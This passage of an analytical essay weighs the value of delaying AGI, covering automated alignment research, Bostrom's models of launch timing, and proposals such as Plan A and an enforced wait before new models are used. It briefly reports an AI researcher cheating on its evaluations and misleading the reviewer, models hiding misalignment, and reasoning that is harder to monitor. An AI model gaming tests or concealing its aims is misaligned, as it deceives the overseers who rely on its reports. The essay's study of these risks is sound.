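Nobody tested whether any of the improvements last through further training on other tasks. An automated researcher also can't fix a failure that no test measures, including failures that first appear in a more powerful model. Studying dangerous behaviour that shows up only after days of independent work would take much longer experiments, so Chen and colleagues worry that automated alignment will advance more slowly than AI's abilities. They also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these the AI resubmitted the same model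 to try for a luckier score, but in some it tried to mislead the reviewer, and more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

### Whether automation makes calendar years matter less

A few more years before AGI would help less with failures like these ten than they once would have, because AI can search through more methods in two days than a human team could test in months. It is much less clear that AI can shorten research whose results are hard to check.

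Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute explain why in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. Someone must eventually use all the evidence to estimate the chance that the new model is scheming. People often misjudge such questions in consistent ways, so an AI trained to win their approval will learn to make the mistakes they don't notice. This could happen even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but here the first clear sign might come only once a dangerous model is already in use.

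They give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but share one assumption. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and the papers show nothing, it falls only to about 5%. Producing more papers with the same AI wouldn't correct a false assumption.

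Human judgement could therefore become the slowest step. Suppose a research programme would take ten years without AI, including two for judgements that only people can make. If AI did everything else ten times faster, the programme would take 2.8 years, which is too long if AGI is two years away but comfortable if it is six. Without AI, it would finish too late in both cases. So automation can make a few extra years more valuable for some research, provided the AI helpers are good enough well before AGI arrives. If judgement took five of the ten years, the programme would take 5.5 years with AI, and a delay of more than six months would make it late even if AGI were six years away.

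Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments in which non-experts use AI to judge work that experts can check, and others in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers for another to find. Before people had to rely on automated research, the results would show how far they could trust it. Someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s has time to run these trials, change the methods and run them again. They also have less reason to spend years on fixes that an automated researcher will soon find in days.

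### Methods that expire

A delay also gives AI designs more time to change. 80,000 Hours estimates that an advance as fundamental as the transformer happens once a decade. If the chance of one is 10% each year, a safety method that works only on today's kind of model has an 81% chance of still applying in two years and a 53% chance in six.

Quick training fixes would lose little of their value if a new design replaced transformers. Many of the automated methods against jailbreaks edited a direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses a request. A new design might have no such direction, but an automated researcher could look for a replacement within days. Interpretability would lose more, because researchers spent years working out how to study transformers and might have to repeat some of those steps. Theory about agents in general would lose least. A later date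 therefore favours theory over interpretability more than it would seem to from the time each needs, though theory may still be too slow.

A new kind of AI might also be harder to align from the start, because it might not learn from human writing as today's models do. Forethought gives the example of a system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft, which would have little understanding of human values to build on. If takeover risk is 20% with today's kind of AI and 40% with its replacement, then with the same 10% yearly chance of a change, waiting six years instead of two raises the average risk from about 24% to 29%. The four extra years of safety work would have to reduce risk by more than five percentage points to offset that increase. Forethought nevertheless expects a later AGI to carry less takeover risk overall.

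Safety methods can also weaken without a new kind of AI. Hobbhahn's plan for 2027 relied heavily on monitoring models' written reasoning. About 20 months after that plan, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared, and its written reasoning is reportedly harder to monitor than that of earlier models. One model doesn't establish a trend, and companies may be able to make reasoning easier to monitor again. Chen and colleagues, for example, propose training automated researchers against tests of how well their reasoning reveals what they are doing. But if the decline continues, an AGI in 2032 could be harder to supervise through its reasoning than one in 2027, despite five more years of research. The plan's other controls, which don't depend on honest reasoning, would then be more important.

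## What a year of delay is worth, and whether to seek one

Some people who say that AGI arriving a few years late changes little are also trying to delay it by a year or two, which may seem odd. Wiblin, who thinks even ten years is too short to prepare comfortably, said in July 2026 that many people inside AI companies are desperate for extra months or years and should get them.

The two positions are compatible, because extra time can do a lot of good without changing which project does the most. Suppose takeover risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year before AGI arrives. One project would remove a tenth of the remaining risk, or 2 percentage points, and another would remove a twentieth, or 1 point. If AGI then arrives a year later than expected, the risk falls to 18% and the projects would remove 1.8 and 0.9 points. The delay reduces the risk by as much as the better project would have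 without it, but the ranking is the same. A campaign for delay is a third project, and its place in the ranking depends on what a further year is worth.

### When waiting pays

State risk is danger that builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, such as having AI that can help make biological weapons but no good defence against them. Let Δ*R* be the fall in takeover risk from one more year of preparation, *s* the state risk during that year, and *b* the cost of receiving AI's benefits a year later. If all three are in percentage points of the value of a good future, delay pays when

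$$\Delta R > s + b$$

In the example, the first year of waiting removes 2 points of risk, the second 1.8, the third 1.6, and so on. If the yearly loss from waiting stays the same, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly cost of waiting (*s* + *b*) | Years worth waiting | Takeover risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 29 | 0.9% |
| 1 point | 7 | 9.6% |
| 2.5 points | 0 | 20% |

*An illustration with invented figures.*

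On the same figures, how much a slip should affect a campaign for delay depends on how much harm waiting does. After four years of slippage the risk is 13%, and the next year removes 1.3 points instead of 2. If a year of waiting does harm equivalent to 1 point of risk, the net gain from another year has dropped from 1 point to 0.3, and the campaign may well rank below other work. If the harm is equivalent to 0.1 points, the net gain has dropped only from 1.9 to 1.2. People who think a slip changes little can therefore keep campaigning for delay if they also think that waiting does little harm, or that safety research won't soon reach diminishing returns.

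### Natural and chosen delay

The value of a year also depends on how it comes about. If AI is harder to build than expected, the delay affects every developer, including those who would cheat on a treaty, and requires no inspections. But much of the extra time comes before researchers have the dangerous systems to study. Governments that choose to delay can do so when the extra time would be more useful.

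In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what the extra time was for. Models couldn't yet deceive people much or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In other words, he thinks Δ*R* was close to zero in 2023 and is now large. Wiblin also thinks the case for slowing down is stronger now than in 2023.

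An agreed delay is also easier to plan around than a later forecast. If governments announce a two-year pause and keep to it, a researcher can start an 18-month project knowing it will finish in time. A forecast that moves two years later can move back, as several did in 2026.

Pausing late also has drawbacks. State risk is higher because the world has to wait with AI that is already dangerous. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If a pause began after that point, such systems would exist throughout it. Chips would also pile up unless the agreement covered them.

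### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out in detail how long it might be worth waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence arrives safely, he supposes that medicine could give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Someone choosing between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it would live longer on average by launching if

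$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%.

The harder question is when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. Let *P* be the current risk of catastrophe, *m*<sub>0</sub> the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards (1/1,400). In Bostrom's basic model, waiting is worthwhile as long as

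$$\text{yearly fall in } P > m_0(1 - P) - m_1$$

This resembles the earlier inequality, with ordinary deaths as the main harm from waiting. At a risk of 20%, the right-hand side is about 1.9 percentage points a year. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it starts out falling by about 2 points a year, which is slightly faster, so the best wait is only eight months.

| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
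|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

*The best wait before launch in Bostrom's basic model.*

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. A short wait is enough if research is fast, and waiting is pointless if it is very slow. The best wait also depends on how people value future life. In the eight-month case, it becomes 2.6 years if people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, and drops to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good.

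Bostrom's death rate looks too high for short delays. He uses one in 40, or 2.5% a year, but the 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the world's population. With a rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, a delay of several years is easier to justify on Bostrom's own moral assumptions than his table suggests.

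His advice to hurry first comes from a second model, which separates the years before AGI from a pause after companies have built it but before they deploy it widely. In one scenario AGI is five years away, and until then safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year. Once researchers have AGI to work with, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months and 25% for the year after that, then falls back to 5%. Those four months remove 30% of the remaining risk, more than the 23% removed in the previous five years. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build AGI now, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. If the starting risk is 80%, it is better to use all five years and then pause for two more.

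Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that safety progress speeds up sharply once AGI arrives. If today's models already teach researchers much of what they would learn from AGI, as Amodei believes, the years before AGI are worth more, which weakens the case for skipping them.

### Who counts

Bostrom says he isn't defending this moral view as correct, and that it might be part of a more complete one. Critics on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still objected to it. One objection, credited there to Jan Kulveit, is that counting years of healthy life leaves out much of what living people want, such as good lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

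A third commenter defended the narrow focus on the grounds that people are having fewer children, most political debate concerns the living, and participants in one survey didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. This is decent evidence that most people aren't longtermists, who give great weight to the many people who may live in the future. But a much weaker concern for future generations is enough to change the result. Suppose someone cares as much about all future generations together as about everyone alive today, and thinks a short delay doesn't harm those generations. Each point of risk removed is then worth twice as much, and the eight-month wait becomes about six years, even with Bostrom's high death rate.

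Longtermists would wait longer still. In 2003 Bostrom showed that very long delays can be best on their view if they lower the risk of extinction. Ordinary deaths then matter little compared with the size of the future, and state risk becomes the main reason not to wait forever. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to stop waiting is when one more year would raise the chance of a safe arrival by the same proportion as that year's state risk. If state risk is 0.1% a year, this implies roughly the 29-year wait in the first table.

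### A decade, a year or two weeks

The AI Futures Project wants about a decade. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Kokotajlo explained its four principles to the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

- AI research continues at a steady pace, without an intelligence explosion.
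- AI companies publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing. He told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that they should reveal everything except the trained models themselves.
- Other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly on the most powerful AI.
- If the deal collapses, its members destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race wouldn't start with far more compute.

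Each country would regulate its own companies and check what the others were doing. According to the plan, this is feasible because about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The plan estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost under $10 billion.

Companies would pause development at top-expert-dominating AI in the mid-2030s and use very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment. If that failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would almost certainly be too short. A misaligned model could hide its misalignment until it was too late, so researchers can't rely on seeing each failure and fixing it. They may also have to stop and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish the alignment work even in ten years.

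Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even then, and thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. On those figures, Plan A removes at least 35 percentage points of risk, so raising its chance of adoption by one point is worth about a third of a point. If the risk is instead 20% without Plan A and 15% with it, ten years of waiting would remove five points, or half a point a year, which is less than the middle cost in the first table.

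In the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees ask for the means to control the speed of development, without naming a length of delay. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous in the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July. Building the means to slow down is a sensible first step for anyone unsure whether to use them. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch soon if the tests keep going well and wait if they don't, so it doesn't set a length of delay in advance either.

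Amodei would use a year or two of delay to work on alignment, interpretability and better testing, and to run AI companies more carefully, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants independent evaluators inside every leading company first, then an agreement among democracies to limit the speed of progress, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

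In November he became more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

These waits would gain much less than a year. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimated that the 60–90-day rule would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if companies kept it up throughout takeoff. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that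 six more generations of Claude might follow once AI was improving itself. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because research could continue with the previous model.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He suggests either Plan A or the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research until development could proceed safely. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risk very small, while Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years.

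### How an attempt at delay could fail

Rivals may not comply with a delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan depends on a joint regime with China. But Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Kokotajlo admitted to Axios that the audience for Plan A probably wouldn't listen.

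American companies lead China by only about half a year, so they can't give up a year or two of progress and stay ahead unless China slows down too. China might slow down without a treaty, since Kokotajlo thinks its progress largely depends on American progress. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country; if he wouldn't, competition with China isn't his decisive objection.

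A badly designed pause could also do harm. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including these:

- It comes too early, achieves nothing and makes people unwilling to pause again.
- Development moves to secret projects or less cautious countries.
- An exemption for national security shifts the work to the military.
- A temporary halt turns into a permanent ban.
- Governments build an oppressive system to enforce it.

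He prefers that a leading company use its own lead to work on safety, because that kind of pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But it is also the shortest kind. A pause set by treaty could last much longer, but it would be more likely to become permanent or to need intrusive enforcement.

Whether to campaign for a pause depends partly on the chance that the campaign backfires. In the first example, with waiting at 1 point a year, a two-year pause is worth 1.8 points, so a campaign with a 10% chance of winning one is worth 0.18 points before counting the risk of backfiring. If the campaign also has a 5% chance of backfiring, it is worthwhile only if the damage would be less than 3.6 points.

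Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But slowing the most advanced research doesn't postpone all of these benefits. The 2025 treaty proposal would preserve access to current, safe AI, and Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at today's level would change the world as much as the internet did.

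In Bostrom's five-year scenario, the best length for a pause depends heavily on the death rate during it. At a starting risk of 50%, the best pause after AGI is 1.3 years, or 6.3 years if medicine has already cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom thinks the death rate is unlikely to fall that fast because new treatments need long trials. He considers it more likely that AI close to AGI would make the world more dangerous. If it doubled the death rate, the best pause at a starting risk of 20% would shrink from nine months to less than four months.
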